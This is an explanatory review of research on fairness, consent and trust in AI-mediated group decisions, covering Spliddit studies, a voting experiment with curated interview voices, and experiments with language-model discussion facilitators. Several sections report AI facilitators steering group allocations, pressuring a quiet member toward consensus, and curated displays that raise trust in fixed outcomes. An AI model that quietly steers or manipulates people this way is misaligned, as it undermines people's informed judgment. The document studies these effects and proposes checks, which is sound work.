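When a group divides work or votes on a policy, somebody usually gets a result they did not want, and the group depends on that person accepting it. In experiments, people found results fairer when they could discuss or change them, and trusted them more when they could hear from the other people involved. But in the main experiment with language models, trust rose even though the researchers had fixed the result beforehand and chosen the voices to match it.

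### Fair shares, fair procedures and consent

Suppose an AI coordinator divides three jobs among Mara, Tom and Ines: writing up the minutes, phoning clients and cleaning the office kitchen. Tom gets the kitchen. If he complains that his job is bigger than the others, he is questioning outcome fairness, which is whether the shares are fair. If he complains that the coordinator never asked him, he is questioning procedural fairness, which is whether the group reached the decision fairly. He may also hate cleaning without thinking the decision was unfair in either sense.

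People judge the fairness of outcomes and procedures by different standards. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a review of 39 studies by Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021), lists equality, equity and need as standards for a fair outcome. When a group divides chores, equality would give everyone the same amount of work, equity would adjust the shares to relevant differences between people, and need would excuse somebody with a bad back from mopping. Procedures count as fair if, for example, they treat everyone consistently and allow a decision to be revoked.

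If Tom wanted another job but accepts the division of jobs as legitimate, he gives losers' consent, even if he doesn't think he got a good deal.

Mara got the job she wanted, so she has little reason to ask how the coordinator chose. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, measured how much a good result affects people's judgment of fairness. They told online workers about an algorithm that would award a qualification giving access to better-paid tasks, then showed each worker a "pass" or "fail" chosen at random. Workers who passed rated the algorithm as fairer, and passing raised ratings more than learning that the algorithm was about equally accurate for different demographic groups. A coordinator that pleases two members out of three could therefore get a good average fairness rating whatever procedure it used. In the scheduling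 survey, even the member left out of the 2 pm option lost nothing.

### A division that is fair on paper

Economists and computer scientists have designed algorithms that provably divide things fairly, given what people say they want. Suppose each member of the team spreads 100 points over the three jobs, giving more points to the jobs they dislike more.

| Job | Mara | Tom | Ines | Time needed |
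|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 20 | 50 | 40 | 30 minutes |
| Kitchen | 50 | 20 | 40 | 2 hours |
| Client calls | 30 | 30 | 20 | 30 minutes |

A program assigns Mara the minutes, Tom the kitchen and Ines the calls. Each rates their own job as a burden of 20 points, and nobody would prefer a colleague's job. No other division could reduce one person's burden without increasing someone else's. The division is perfect by these standards, but Tom works four times as long as the others.

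Lee and Baykal (2017), in *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions*, studied how people judge divisions made by Spliddit, a public website that applies fair-division algorithms to rent, chores, goods and credit for shared work. In their first study, 55 people in groups of two to five divided imaginary rent or chores, or real snacks or prize money. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the fairness of their own result 5.04 on average and the group's result 4.95. Lee and Baykal report that 30% found their own result less than fair and 36% found the group's result less than fair, though these figures include people who chose the neutral midpoint.

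The interviews show why a provably fair division can seem unfair. About two thirds of participants thought everyone should get an equal amount, measured in money or number of tasks, even if the division matched their preferences. One person who had come out ahead said it was nice to get more, "but it's also not fair." Some wanted to give something up for an older member or for someone with less money, but the algorithm is based on the assumption that people want the best result for themselves.

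Giving everyone the same number of points also assumes that everyone cares equally. Tom might dislike all three jobs far more than Ines does, but he could not show that with his 100 points. Some participants said that their preferences were weaker or stronger than other people's.

The numbers people entered were also unreliable. For chores, Spliddit picked one as a baseline and asked people how many times they would do one chore to avoid doing another once. Someone with a strong dislike might answer ten where another person would answer two, and such differences skewed the division for the whole group. Other people entered false preferences to get what they wanted or to help somebody else. The mathematical proof covers only the step from stated preferences to shares, so it doesn't rule out these problems.

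### Dividing the chores by discussion

In Lee and Baykal's second study, 103 people in 33 groups divided up and then did real chores to get a laboratory kitchen ready for a party. They washed dishes, mopped, made tea and coffee, and sorted rubbish and papers. Sixteen groups divided the work with Spliddit, with each member entering preferences privately. The other seventeen had up to ten minutes to talk it over.

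People who had used discussion rated the fairness of their own share 6.0 out of 7, compared with 4.76 for those who had used the algorithm. They also rated the whole group's division higher, at 6 compared with 4, though the paper's standard error of 4.31 for the algorithm is impossible on a seven-point scale and must be a misprint. Ratings did not change after people finished the work, so relief at having settled the matter does not fully explain the difference.

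Some people who had done badly in the discussion blamed themselves. One admitted they had "kind of got the short end of the stick" but called the result fair because they had volunteered. This is close to losers' consent. Discussion also let people see what each person minded, and about a quarter of participants said they had taken something on for the sake of the others.

However, the advantage of discussion depended on who was judging. People who tended to lead discussions rated the group's division as much fairer than the algorithm's, while people with little influence in groups rated the two about equally. One participant who took the lead recalled, "I was able to get my pick of tasks." A quieter one waited while the others chose and ended up with the dishes. Lee and Baykal did not find that influential people rated their own shares any differently, so they weren't necessarily taking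 the best tasks. But the procedure that the most confident members prefer may not serve the quiet ones best, and in the first study a quarter of participants valued Spliddit for sparing them an awkward conversation.

The comparison also changed several things at once. People in discussions knew one another's preferences, could bargain, and had agreed to the result, while none of this was true of Spliddit users. The study therefore can't separate distrust of an algorithm from dislike of a secret ballot with no appeal.

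### Showing the numbers and changing the result

Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, added some of the missing features to Spliddit. They had 71 people in 23 groups divide food they could keep, such as crisps and chocolate bars. Participants saw the result and rated its fairness. They then saw an explanation of the algorithm and a table of everyone's preferences and shares, and rated the result again. Before a third rating, each person could try other divisions on screen, and the group could discuss and change the result.

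The paper reports separate averages for people who were satisfied at the start and people who were not. Combining the two sets gives these averages for everyone on the seven-point scale.

| When participants gave the rating | Own share | Whole group's division |
|---|---|---|
| After the algorithm's result | 5.38 | 4.79 |
| After the explanation | 5.19 | 5.04 |
| After the chance to change it | 6.00 | 5.92 |

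The explanation made little difference on average because it helped some people and upset others. Some learned that a colleague had actually wanted the item they had been feeling sorry about. Others, who had assumed that everyone got their first choice, learned that someone had done badly.

Some people also disagreed with the algorithm's idea of fairness. It multiplies together everyone's points, which measure how much each person values what they receive, and picks the division with the highest product. For example, it would pick a division that gives three people 60, 60 and 40 points (a product of 144,000) over one that gives each of them 50 (a product of 125,000). One participant would rather have narrowed the gap between the highest and lowest point totals, even if that lowered the totals.

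The chance to change the result helped much more. Among the 27 people least happy with their own share, the average rose from 3.56 to 4.04 after the explanation, then to 5.22 after they could change the result. Part of that rise would probably have happened anyway, because people selected for a low first rating tend to give a higher one next time. The averages for everyone avoid this problem, but the phases always came in the same order, and the last one combined control with a friendly conversation.

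Only 22% of the groups changed anything, so most people who became more satisfied still received the same share. Seventeen participants said that trying alternatives had convinced them that the algorithm's division might be the best available. That is a good reason to consent, because they had looked for something better. Others learned the reasons behind the numbers. After learning that one group member wanted an item for a flight, another thought she should have it.

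Acceptance also grew for less reassuring reasons. Twelve people blamed any unfairness on participants for entering the wrong numbers, and one said, "if you feel it's unfair, that's your fault." Seven found it hard to say they were unhappy when the table showed they had a respectable score. One of them had received her second choice and felt she could not object when everyone could see how highly she had ranked it. In another group, someone offered an item to a person who valued it more, and both were content. The exchange did not happen after a third member pointed out how much the giver's score would fall. A group could look more united after seeing the scores partly because the person who lost out had stopped complaining.

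People's judgments of fairness also depend on how researchers ask about it. In *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division*, Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues (2025) had online workers play pirates sharing treasure. When each pirate's share was worth at least an equal fraction of the whole by that pirate's own valuation, 85% found their share fair. Under a weaker guarantee, which lets a share fall short by up to the value of one item, 78% did, and the difference was not statistically significant. But people judged their shares less favourably when offered a swap with another pirate than when asked whether the share was acceptable, so someone may call a share acceptable and still prefer another.

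Participants also judged their shares fairer when they could see what everyone had received but not how much the others valued it. This suits a coordinator that hears people in private, since it could publish the shares and keep the preferences confidential. However, it also means fairness ratings can rise when people know less.

The experiments with Spliddit are best read as evidence about an older kind of tool. The website calculated shares from the numbers people entered, and even the 2019 version explained them only with a diagram and a table. It could not ask Tom why he gave the kitchen only 20 points, or tell him that Mara has a skin allergy to the cleaning products. A current language model can do both, and might avoid many of the objections that participants raised. It is also more likely than a table of numbers to talk Tom into accepting a bad division.

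### An experiment in which everyone loses

Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested losers' consent directly. Their 181 participants, recruited online in the United States, voted on three proposals: raising the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour, using race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and strongly prioritising domestic over foreign applicants. The decision shown after each vote was made up and always went against the participant.

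The experiment varied two things. Some participants had talked by voice to an AI interviewer a week earlier about their lives, their work and the three topics. Some saw a display of other people's views and experiences before learning the decision. About a quarter of the participants did both, about a quarter did neither, and the rest did one or the other.

The display showed each interviewee as a small figure, placed from left to right by how strongly a language model predicted they would support the proposal. Clicking on a figure brought up a short biography, extracts from the interview and the person's recorded voice. Participants had to look at three people, one each with low, medium and high predicted support, and could then explore others. On average they opened about four profiles and listened to six minutes of audio.

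Fulay and colleagues measured the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. They report 90% intervals, which are about a sixth narrower than the usual 95% intervals.

| Judgment | Effect of the display | Effect of the interview |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the process | 0.71 (0.41 to 1.01) | 0.19 (−0.11 to 0.50) |
| Understanding of the decisions | 0.77 (0.47 to 1.07) | 0.19 (−0.12 to 0.50) |
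| Willingness to comply | 0.34 (0.04 to 0.64) | 0.11 (−0.20 to 0.42) |
| Feeling heard | 0.29 (0.04 to 0.54) | 0.51 (0.25 to 0.76) |

The display had large effects on trust and understanding, and 95% intervals for both would still exclude zero. Its effect on willingness to comply is less certain (*p* = .06), and a 95% interval would include zero. The display did not measurably change what people thought of the proposals, so they seem to have trusted the process more without being persuaded by the other side.

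Being interviewed made people feel more heard but did not clearly raise their trust. The scale for feeling heard was weak because answers to its three questions were not very consistent with one another. On the most direct question, "I felt heard during this process," the interview raised answers by about two points out of seven, while the display barely raised them. Feeling included in a live discussion, where other members can reply, may differ from being heard by a machine.

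### Why the interview weakened the display

The two treatments did not add up. Apart from adjustments for age, politics and other characteristics, the estimated difference in trust between a given participant and someone who had neither treatment is

0.71 × *D* + 0.19 × *I* − 0.53 × *D* × *I*

where *D* is 1 for people who saw the display and *I* is 1 for people who did the interview (otherwise they are 0). For someone with the display alone, the formula gives 0.71. For someone with both, it gives 0.37. Among people who had done the interview, then, the display raised trust by only 0.18, an effect too small for groups of this size to distinguish reliably from zero. The 90% interval for the −0.53 is wide (−0.95 to −0.11), but it excludes zero.

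The 0.71 figure is therefore for people who had voted but not been interviewed. An AI mediator normally consults everyone it decides for, so the smaller figure may be a better guide to how such a display would affect Mara, Tom and Ines.

Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had given an interview felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing, which is plausible. If Tom spends 45 minutes explaining why he can't clean the kitchen and is assigned it anyway, he may be angrier than if nobody had asked. One interviewed participant who did not see the display said of winning that "they must have listened," but would not have felt heard after losing.

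Recruitment might also explain part of the difference. The researchers invited the interviewed people back after a week and recruited new people for the other groups. People who agree to share a recording of their voice and return for a second session may differ from those who do neither. The adjustments reduce this problem but cannot rule it out.

### Real voices in a selected crowd

Every participant had to lose, so Fulay and colleagues chose the profiles each one saw to be consistent with a loss. They drew the profiles from the same set of interviews, but sampled them so that average predicted support would be low for people who favored a proposal and high for people who opposed it. Supporters of the $30 minimum wage saw a crowd with average support of 41 out of 100 and learned that the proposal had failed. Opponents saw a crowd with average support of 63 and learned that it had passed.

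The researchers could have changed the predicted scores instead. They decided against it because participants might notice a low score for someone who spoke warmly of a higher minimum wage, and would then trust the system less. So each profile reasonably matched what the person had said, and the selection affected the makeup of the crowd as a whole, where no participant could see it.

Trust still rose. The largest increase among the questions about trust, 1.47 points out of seven, was for "I trust the legitimacy of the votes that came of this process," even though there were no such votes. The statement closest to losers' consent was that people would view decisions they disagreed with as legitimately created. Agreement with it rose by 0.69 points, which is not statistically significant after correcting for testing several questions at once. Agreement that they would still adhere to such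 decisions rose by only 0.14 points, which is not significant either. The display seems to have done more to convince people that the result was genuine than to make them willing to abide by it.

The follow-up interviews are consistent with this. One participant without the display called the system a "black box" and suspected that the result was rigged, which was close to the truth. Some who saw the display wondered whether the percentages were real, and one of them was reassured to find their own recording there. The recording was genuine, but it could not show whether the rest of the crowd was representative.

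Fulay and colleagues wanted to help people accept decisions by grounding them in real experiences, not to build a tool for manipulation. Arranging for everyone to lose is a sensible way to study losing, and they explain the selection openly in the paper. But an organisation that has already made up its mind could use the same method to manipulate people by choosing whose voices each person hears, without inventing any quotations. The experiment had no group with a representative display, so we can't tell whether honesty would have earned any more trust.

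The decisions had no consequences either. Nobody's wages changed, and participants only had to say whether they would comply, whereas Lee and Baykal's participants had to mop the floor. The experiment also had no winners, so it can't show whether the display narrows the gap between winners and losers or just makes everyone more trusting.

### What would make the trust deserved

This trust would be better founded if it depended on things that members can check. The simplest check is to show everybody the same crowd and let them compare screens. If Mara, who supports the minimum wage, and Tom, who opposes it, had compared theirs, they would have quickly discovered that her display averaged 41 and his 63, so the same proposal had failed on her screen and passed on his.

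The display should also keep predictions separate from votes. The language model placed people on the correct side of a proposal only 82% of the time. Participants could correct the prediction about themselves, but for a binding decision the group needs to count actual votes and give each member a way to confirm that theirs was included. For larger groups, an independent auditor could check how the system chose the featured profiles.

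Several of Fulay and colleagues' participants similarly wanted to know who had voted and how, why a proposal had passed or failed, and whether they could vote again. One objected that majority support is not a reason, because it doesn't show whether a policy is good for business. Another would respect the decision but expected to be able to protest and write letters. This is still full consent, because a person can accept a decision as legitimate while trying to overturn it.

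A further experiment could test whether people's trust depends on the process being honest. Researchers would hold a real vote, then show some of the losers a representative display and others a skewed one, with the same recordings and design. They could give half of each group the means to check the selection, and let everyone appeal. If losers trusted the skewed display just as much even when they could check it, their trust would not be evidence that the process was honest. A small team can run a test more easily. Tom can ask to see how the coordinator reached its division, propose that the three of them take turns with the kitchen, and see whether anything changes.

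## Feeling included and being steered: live discussions with an AI facilitator

Tom can challenge a division of chores once the coordinator has posted it, but an AI facilitator gives him less to challenge because it leaves the decision to the group. Three large experiments recorded what people thought of such facilitators and what their groups did. With a facilitator, groups dividing money between charities agreed no more than they did without one, and one charity received less money. Groups choosing a host city shared more information but still mostly picked the wrong city. Groups hiring a professor found the right candidate more often but rated their discussions no better than unaided groups did.

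### Dividing real money between charities

Parisi and colleagues had groups of three people complete three rounds, each with three different charities. In each round, members privately divided a budget among them, chatted for five minutes, and then divided the budget again on their own. The nine charities ranged from ocean clean-up to aid for Sudan.

In the main study, 675 people took part in one round without a facilitator and two rounds with different ones, both running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. One facilitator mostly summarised. The other watched for six problems, such as one member dominating or the group agreeing before anyone had given a reason, and stepped in when it detected one. Both were told not to introduce ideas of their own. A smaller study of 204 people compared Gemini, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini, each given only a short instruction to help the group agree on an exact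 split.

To measure agreement, the researchers used a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the average squared difference between members' amounts for the same charity, and *D*ₑ is the average squared difference between any two amounts in the group. They then converted alpha to a score of (300α + 100) / 4, with a minimum of 0, so full agreement gives 100.

Suppose Mara splits $100 as 50, 30 and 20, Tom as 40, 40 and 20, and Ines as 30, 30 and 40. Then *D*ₒ is about 178 and *D*ₑ is 200, so alpha is 0.11 and the score is 33. If Ines adopts Tom's split after the chat, the score rises to 87.

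The measure is unreliable when everyone wants a nearly equal split. Three members who choose splits of 34/33/33, 33/34/33 and 33/33/34 differ by at most a dollar on any charity, but they score 0 because their amounts for the same charity vary even more than their amounts overall. This probably didn't distort the main result, since other measures in the appendix without this problem also show only small differences between conditions.

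These are the averages from the main study.

| Measure | No facilitator | Summarising facilitator | Problem-spotting facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement before the chat | 51.8 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| Agreement after the chat | 80.7 | 82.2 | 77.5 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Satisfaction with the outcome (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Messages from the three members | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
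| Unevenness of members' turns | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| Words from the three members | 134 | 128 | 132 |
| Words from the facilitator | 0 | 186 | 120 |

Talking brought people much closer together, but neither facilitator significantly added to that. Agreement rose by an average of 28.9 points without a facilitator and 26.4 with the problem-spotting one, which doesn't match Parisi and colleagues' description of the facilitators' effects on agreement as consistently positive.

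The facilitator also had little room to increase agreement, since at least half of the unaided groups ended in complete agreement, perhaps because more agreement gave a group more say over the money. A facilitator might achieve more in a bitter dispute or in a discussion longer than five minutes.

### What participants meant by inclusive

Parisi and colleagues report that when participants compared the rounds at the end, they clearly preferred having a facilitator. Many praised its inclusivity, saying for instance that it "made sure everyone was heard." In the abstract, the researchers call inclusivity the main reason for the preference, but this is true only if the comments about both facilitators are added together. People who preferred the summarising facilitator mentioned its recaps and coordination more often than inclusivity (141 comments against 90), and people who preferred the other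 one mentioned its questions more often (134 against 106).

The size of the preference is harder to judge. Among people who preferred no facilitator, the researchers counted 239 comments saying the group already agreed. If each came from a different person, at least 35% of participants preferred to talk without AI. People with no preference would pick the unaided round about a third of the time, because there were two facilitated rounds and one unaided round. The researchers may have counted some comments more than once, but "consistently preferred" could still be too strong.

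Turn-taking did not become more equal. The unevenness in the table is the variance in the number of messages each member sent, which is 0 when everybody sends the same number. A variance of 2.22 means members typically differed from their group's average of five messages by about 1.5 messages. The problem-spotting facilitator detected uneven participation 277 times and chose to invite quiet members 251 times, but this had almost no effect on how evenly members participated.

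Parisi and colleagues call this combination an "illusion of inclusion." The phrase may be unfair to the participants, because turns are only one part of being included. *Measuring Inclusion in Interaction* (2026), which proposes ways to analyse group learning, distinguishes between who gets to speak, whether the tone is safe and respectful, and whose ideas the group takes up. Ines could send four messages in both rounds but see her idea restated only when a facilitator is present. She might then be right to call that discussion more inclusive, even though her number of turns would be the same.

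Her own rating should still have gone up, but the average rating for feeling heard did not. Participants gave that rating right after each round, before comparing the rounds. They may have credited the facilitator with a good atmosphere that groups without a facilitator had also enjoyed.

The smaller study suggests that people also took a lot of text as a sign of useful work. GPT-5 mini wrote 579 words per discussion, almost six times as many as the three people in it. Participants rated its contribution to productivity 4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for Claude 4.5 Haiku, which wrote 226 words. Yet agreement rose by 17.3 points with GPT-5 mini and 27.9 with Haiku, though this difference could be due to chance, and people felt slightly less heard with GPT-5 mini.

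Parisi and colleagues write in the abstract that participants reported greater trust in the process under the conditions that steered them, but the survey in the appendix has no question about trust. The nearest questions that people answered in all three conditions are the two in the table, about feeling heard and being satisfied, and neither shows an increase. The experiment is therefore evidence about which kind of discussion people prefer, but it doesn't show that steering and trust rise together.

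### Where the $5.50 went

The facilitators affected how groups divided the money. Compared with people in unaided groups, participants gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less after discussions with the problem-spotting facilitator and 3.8 points less after discussions with the summarising one.

If the fund would otherwise have received an equal third of a $100 budget, losing 5.5 points cuts its share from $33.33 to $27.83, or by about a sixth, and the other two charities share the difference. The main study paid out $6,281 over 675 rounds, about $9.30 per round, and each group discussed the fund once. Ignoring the extra weight for groups that agreed, the two facilitators together cost the fund roughly $65, compared with the $712 it received from that study. No group would have noticed the loss, and it didn't show up in the average agreement scores.

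Parisi and colleagues think that the facilitator's summaries caused the shift. When one member proposes an unusual split, the facilitator repeats it alongside the others, which makes it more prominent and perhaps more respectable. It then becomes an anchor, a figure that pulls people's later judgments towards it. This fits their finding that the shifts tended to be larger for charities where people's allocations varied more, since those discussions contain more unusual numbers to repeat.

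The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Unusual proposals can be high or low, so repeating them would lower the fund's share only if most of the unusual proposals for it were low. The bigger shift occurred with the facilitator that mainly asked questions, although the explanation would predict it for the one that summarised. The researchers based the explanation on reading transcripts and have not tested it. A direct test would have the facilitator leave a randomly chosen proposal out of its summary, and measure whether the group then moved less towards that proposal.

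Some transcripts from the smaller study show more obvious kinds of influence. In one, GPT-5 mini offered three splits before anyone in the group had suggested one, and two of the three members later replied by naming one of them. In another, two members had accepted a split that divided the money equally between two animal charities and gave nothing to housing for orphans. Gemini asked the third member by name whether they were comfortable with that split, and added that the group would have a clear consensus once this person confirmed. The third member agreed five seconds later.

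That message invites a quiet member to speak but also makes it awkward to say no, so a participant and a critic could honestly disagree about whether it is inclusive or a form of pressure. In this case, the third member later said they had been thinking the same way, so the pressure may not have mattered.

The statistical evidence for steering is weaker than the *p*-value below 0.001 suggests. Parisi and colleagues present the analysis as exploratory, meaning they did not plan the study around it, and they looked at nine charities under two facilitators. If they ran their test on individual members' allocations, it would also overstate the certainty, because the answers of three people who have just talked to one another aren't independent. Since each group discussed each charity only once, the comparison is between different groups, some of which may have liked the fund less from the start.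 Comparing how far members moved from their first allocations would largely correct for such differences.

The experiment had no human facilitator either. A person who summarises might repeat unusual numbers just as often, so the shift may come from facilitation in general and not from AI.

People who cared more about how the money was divided were less likely to prefer the unaided round (a modest correlation of −0.32), even though they had more reason to mind being steered. They presumably wanted help reaching a good decision, and they had no way to see that the help might also change it.

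### A right answer that no member can see alone

No split of the money was correct, so nobody can say whether the fund should have received the $5.50 it lost. A hidden-profile task has a correct answer, but researchers divide the information among group members so that they must combine what they know to find it. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced this kind of experiment in 1985.

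In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) asked 281 groups of five to choose one of three invented cities to host a sporting event. Ten facts described each city. A good fact counted +1, a bad one −1 and an irrelevant one 0. The table shows each city's total for the full set of facts and for the facts each member received.

| Facts available to | Eldoron | Myloria | Cragnio |
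|---|---|---|---|
| The whole group together | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Blue | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Orange | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Green, Pink and Red (each) | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Eldoron is the best city by a wide margin, but every member starts with reasons to prefer Myloria. All five know about Myloria's nightlife, while only one knows that visitors complain about its traffic. Only one member knows that Eldoron has pleasant breezes. Myloria wins unanimously if the members just vote, and it also wins if they mostly discuss what they all already know, as groups tend to do.

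The researchers randomly assigned the groups to four conditions. Some groups had no help, and some saw a single message at the start that encouraged them to share what they knew. Others had a sixth participant as facilitator, and the rest had GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, as facilitator. GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it. The human and AI facilitators had the same basic instructions to draw everybody out and keep track of pros and cons, and neither could see any facts about the cities.

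### More facts, same mistake

Groups with the AI mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than unaided groups did, and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. The human facilitators did not significantly increase the number of facts mentioned. The AI mainly affected the quietest members. In 61% of its groups, every member contributed at least one new fact, compared with 47% of groups with a human facilitator and 39% of unaided groups.

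But the groups did not choose better. Eldoron won in 31% of unaided groups, 21% of groups that saw the message, 30% of groups with a human and 23% of groups with the AI. These differences could easily be due to chance. Choosing a city at random would have been right a third of the time.

Alsobay and colleagues then calculated what each group would have chosen if it had simply added up the good and bad facts its members mentioned. By that rule, 63% of the groups with the AI would have picked Eldoron, but only 23% did. Among groups without the AI, 60% would have picked it and 31% did. In many groups, members mentioned the decisive facts in the chat but did not use them.

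Members seem to have given more weight to facts about the city they already favoured. In a statistical model of the choices, it took almost two extra points for Eldoron to offset one extra point for Myloria. This pattern fits earlier research in which people discounted information that conflicted with their first impression, though the model can't establish what caused it. The AI's instructions were about collecting information, so the AI had little influence on how people weighed it.

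Participants did not notice the improvement or the failure. They felt that they had contributed and influenced the decision, and that the discussion was productive, with no meaningful differences between conditions. They also rated their own success highly, although about three quarters of the groups had picked the wrong city. At least 77% of members in each condition would have chosen the same group again.

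This is the reverse of the charity experiment. More people took part when the AI was present, but the average member didn't feel any more able to contribute. One likely reason is that the AI mainly affected the one or two members who would otherwise have contributed nothing new, so the average over five people barely changed. Researchers could detect such a change with a question about inclusion only if they looked separately at the members who spoke least.

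### What people noticed about the facilitator

Participants were better judges of what the facilitator did in front of them. They rated the AI above the human facilitators for encouraging people to share information (by 0.41 points out of five) and for summarising (by 0.59). The rating for encouraging sharing matches the count of facts. The AI addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators.

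Participants also found the AI more distracting than the human facilitators, by 0.38 points, though neither scored badly. The AI's messages averaged 79 words and the humans' averaged 9, so each AI message took up much of the chat window. Some participants welcomed being called on, but another felt pressured and wrote that it was "like it singled me out."

As in the Habermas Machine experiments, the human facilitators were amateurs. They sent nine-word messages to strangers, and a good professional would presumably have done more. Alsobay and colleagues found that professional facilitators in the United States typically charge $1,500 to $3,000 a day. When asked what they would want next time, most participants tended to choose whatever they had just had, including no facilitator, so their stated preference is weak evidence that any one kind of help is best.

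An AI facilitator may distract people less if it writes less. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) compares a facilitator designed by experts with one that learned when to speak. The learned version used 29% fewer words, and participants praised its patience and apparent neutrality. Participants commonly complained that the facilitators in that experiment followed up with only one or two people. Fewer messages did not automatically make participants more satisfied, so whom the facilitator addresses probably matters too.

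### When more groups got it right

The hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues is also a hidden-profile task, and its facilitators did raise the share of groups choosing correctly, from 32.6% to 56.5%. The right candidate, A, had four "exceptional" ratings, while B and C had three each. One member's information favored A, another's favored B and the third's favored C.

The researchers count a group as correct only if its vote is unanimous, so the score reflects both how often members agree and how often they are right. A facilitator could raise it just by getting split groups to agree. The paper doesn't report how often groups agreed on a wrong candidate, but readers can calculate this from its other figures.

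The odds of a unanimous vote were 4.11 times as high with private facilitators as in unaided groups, and 4.75 times as high with a shared one. With 46 groups in each condition, those ratios fit 23 unanimous groups without a facilitator (23/23 = 1), 37 with private facilitators (37/9 = 4.11) and 38 with a shared one (38/8 = 4.75). Subtracting the groups that agreed on the correct answer from these counts gives the number that agreed on a wrong one.

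| Result of the vote | No facilitator | Private facilitators | Shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three chose the right candidate | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| All three chose the same wrong candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Members disagreed | 23 | 9 | 8 |

About one in four facilitated groups agreed on a wrong candidate, compared with about one in six unaided groups, though the increase could be due to chance. More importantly, facilitation did not make agreement a better sign that a group was right. Of the groups that agreed, 65% were right without a facilitator, 70% with private facilitators and 68% with a shared one. The facilitators mainly brought split groups to agreement.

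That is still useful to a committee that has to reach a joint decision. But members who see everybody agree may feel more confident than they should, and when nobody opposes a wrong choice, there is no dissenter to ask the group to reconsider it. The facilitator argued for a neglected alternative when a group seemed to settle too quickly, but many groups still agreed on the wrong person.

Córdova and colleagues also counted the groups that chose A and in which all three members had, by the end, seen enough to work out for themselves that A was best. There were 9 such groups among the unaided groups, 10 among those with private facilitators and 13 among those with a shared one. Compared with unaided groups, groups with private facilitators made 11 more correct decisions but only one more fully informed one. In most of the additional correct groups, at least one member seems to have gone along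 with A without having seen why it was best. This analysis is exploratory and the numbers are small, but a high success rate evidently doesn't mean that every member understood the decision.

### The same help in private or in public

Groups with private and shared facilitators reached the same accuracy in different ways. Those with a shared facilitator brought up more of the facts about A that only one member had received, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.7 in unaided groups. Groups with private facilitators did not clearly share more of these facts (1.9), but for the same amount of discussion they repeated what everyone already knew about half as often.

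The shared facilitator had its largest lead in the ratings, 0.56 points out of five, on the feeling of collaborating with it. The ratings differed significantly on all eight questions except whether the facilitator raised useful alternatives.

People with a shared facilitator see more of its prompts, which probably explains some of the gap. Mara and Tom can see a shared facilitator's prompt to Ines, whereas only Ines sees a private one. 59% of people with a shared facilitator saw at least one prompt to a quiet member, compared with 22% of people with a private one. People who see more encouragement are more likely to say that the facilitator encouraged people, even if both kinds of facilitator helped each person equally.

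A shared message also lets members check how the facilitator treats each of them. If it tells everyone that Tom prefers candidate C, Tom can correct it, which he couldn't do if it told only Mara. This is a good reason to prefer the shared version even when accuracy is the same. But a public prompt can embarrass somebody, as it did in the city experiment, and a private channel may suit a person who is reluctant to contradict a manager.

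The difference disappeared when people rated the discussion instead of the facilitator. Whether they had a shared facilitator, private ones or none, they gave similar ratings for how well the discussion flowed, how much effort it took and whether members pooled their information. A manager who relied on those ratings would have concluded that the facilitator had no effect, even though it raised the success rate by 24 percentage points.

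### Why the results differ

These are the features of the tasks most likely to matter.

| Feature | Charities | Host city | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | None | Yes, but members had to judge the facts | Yes, by a rule that members knew |
| Starting positions | Members' own preferences | All five favour the same wrong city | One of three favours the right candidate |
| Reward | More say for groups that agree | Flat payment | Bonus if all choose correctly |
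| When the AI posts | When it judges that it would help | Every 90 seconds | When it judges that it would help |
| Effect on the decision | Agreement unchanged, one charity's share fell | More facts, no better choice | More correct unanimous choices |

The most important difference between the two hidden-profile tasks may be the members' starting positions. In the hiring groups, somebody already had a reason to argue for A, and the members could see that they disagreed. In the city groups, nobody initially had a reason to argue for Eldoron, and because members agreed on Myloria early, they had little reason to reconsider when new facts arrived.

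The hiring groups were also told that the best candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings. The facilitator's summaries listed those ratings for each candidate, so they were close to a running score. The city groups had to decide for themselves how much nightlife mattered compared with traffic, and a list of pros and cons doesn't settle that.

The shared hiring facilitator also had the advantage of instructions that listed which subjects each member had private information about, such as mentorship and teaching for one member. The instructions did not include how the candidates rated, but they allowed the facilitator to direct questions to the members who had the relevant information. A facilitator in a real meeting would seldom have such guidance, and GPT-4o did not have it in the city experiment.

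Other differences could explain part of the gap. The hiring facilitator ran on GPT-5, a newer model. Alsobay and colleagues also accepted a majority vote as a group's answer, while Córdova and colleagues did not. If they had, some of the 23 split groups without a facilitator might have counted as correct, and the improvement would look smaller. To separate these explanations, researchers could run both facilitators on both tasks and score all groups by the same rule.

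Across the three experiments, ratings matched results best when people judged something they could observe, such as whether the facilitator drew out information. Ratings of how good the discussion was matched poorly because people couldn't compare it with the one they would have had otherwise, and better survey wording can't fully solve that problem.

A workplace can compare meetings with and without the facilitator, which a single participant cannot do. For a few months, it could switch the facilitator on for a random half of its routine meetings and have everyone write down their preferred option before the discussion starts. If groups keep moving towards one department's proposals in the facilitated meetings but not in the others, that is evidence of steering, whatever participants thought of the meetings.

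## How confidence in an AI-assisted decision forms

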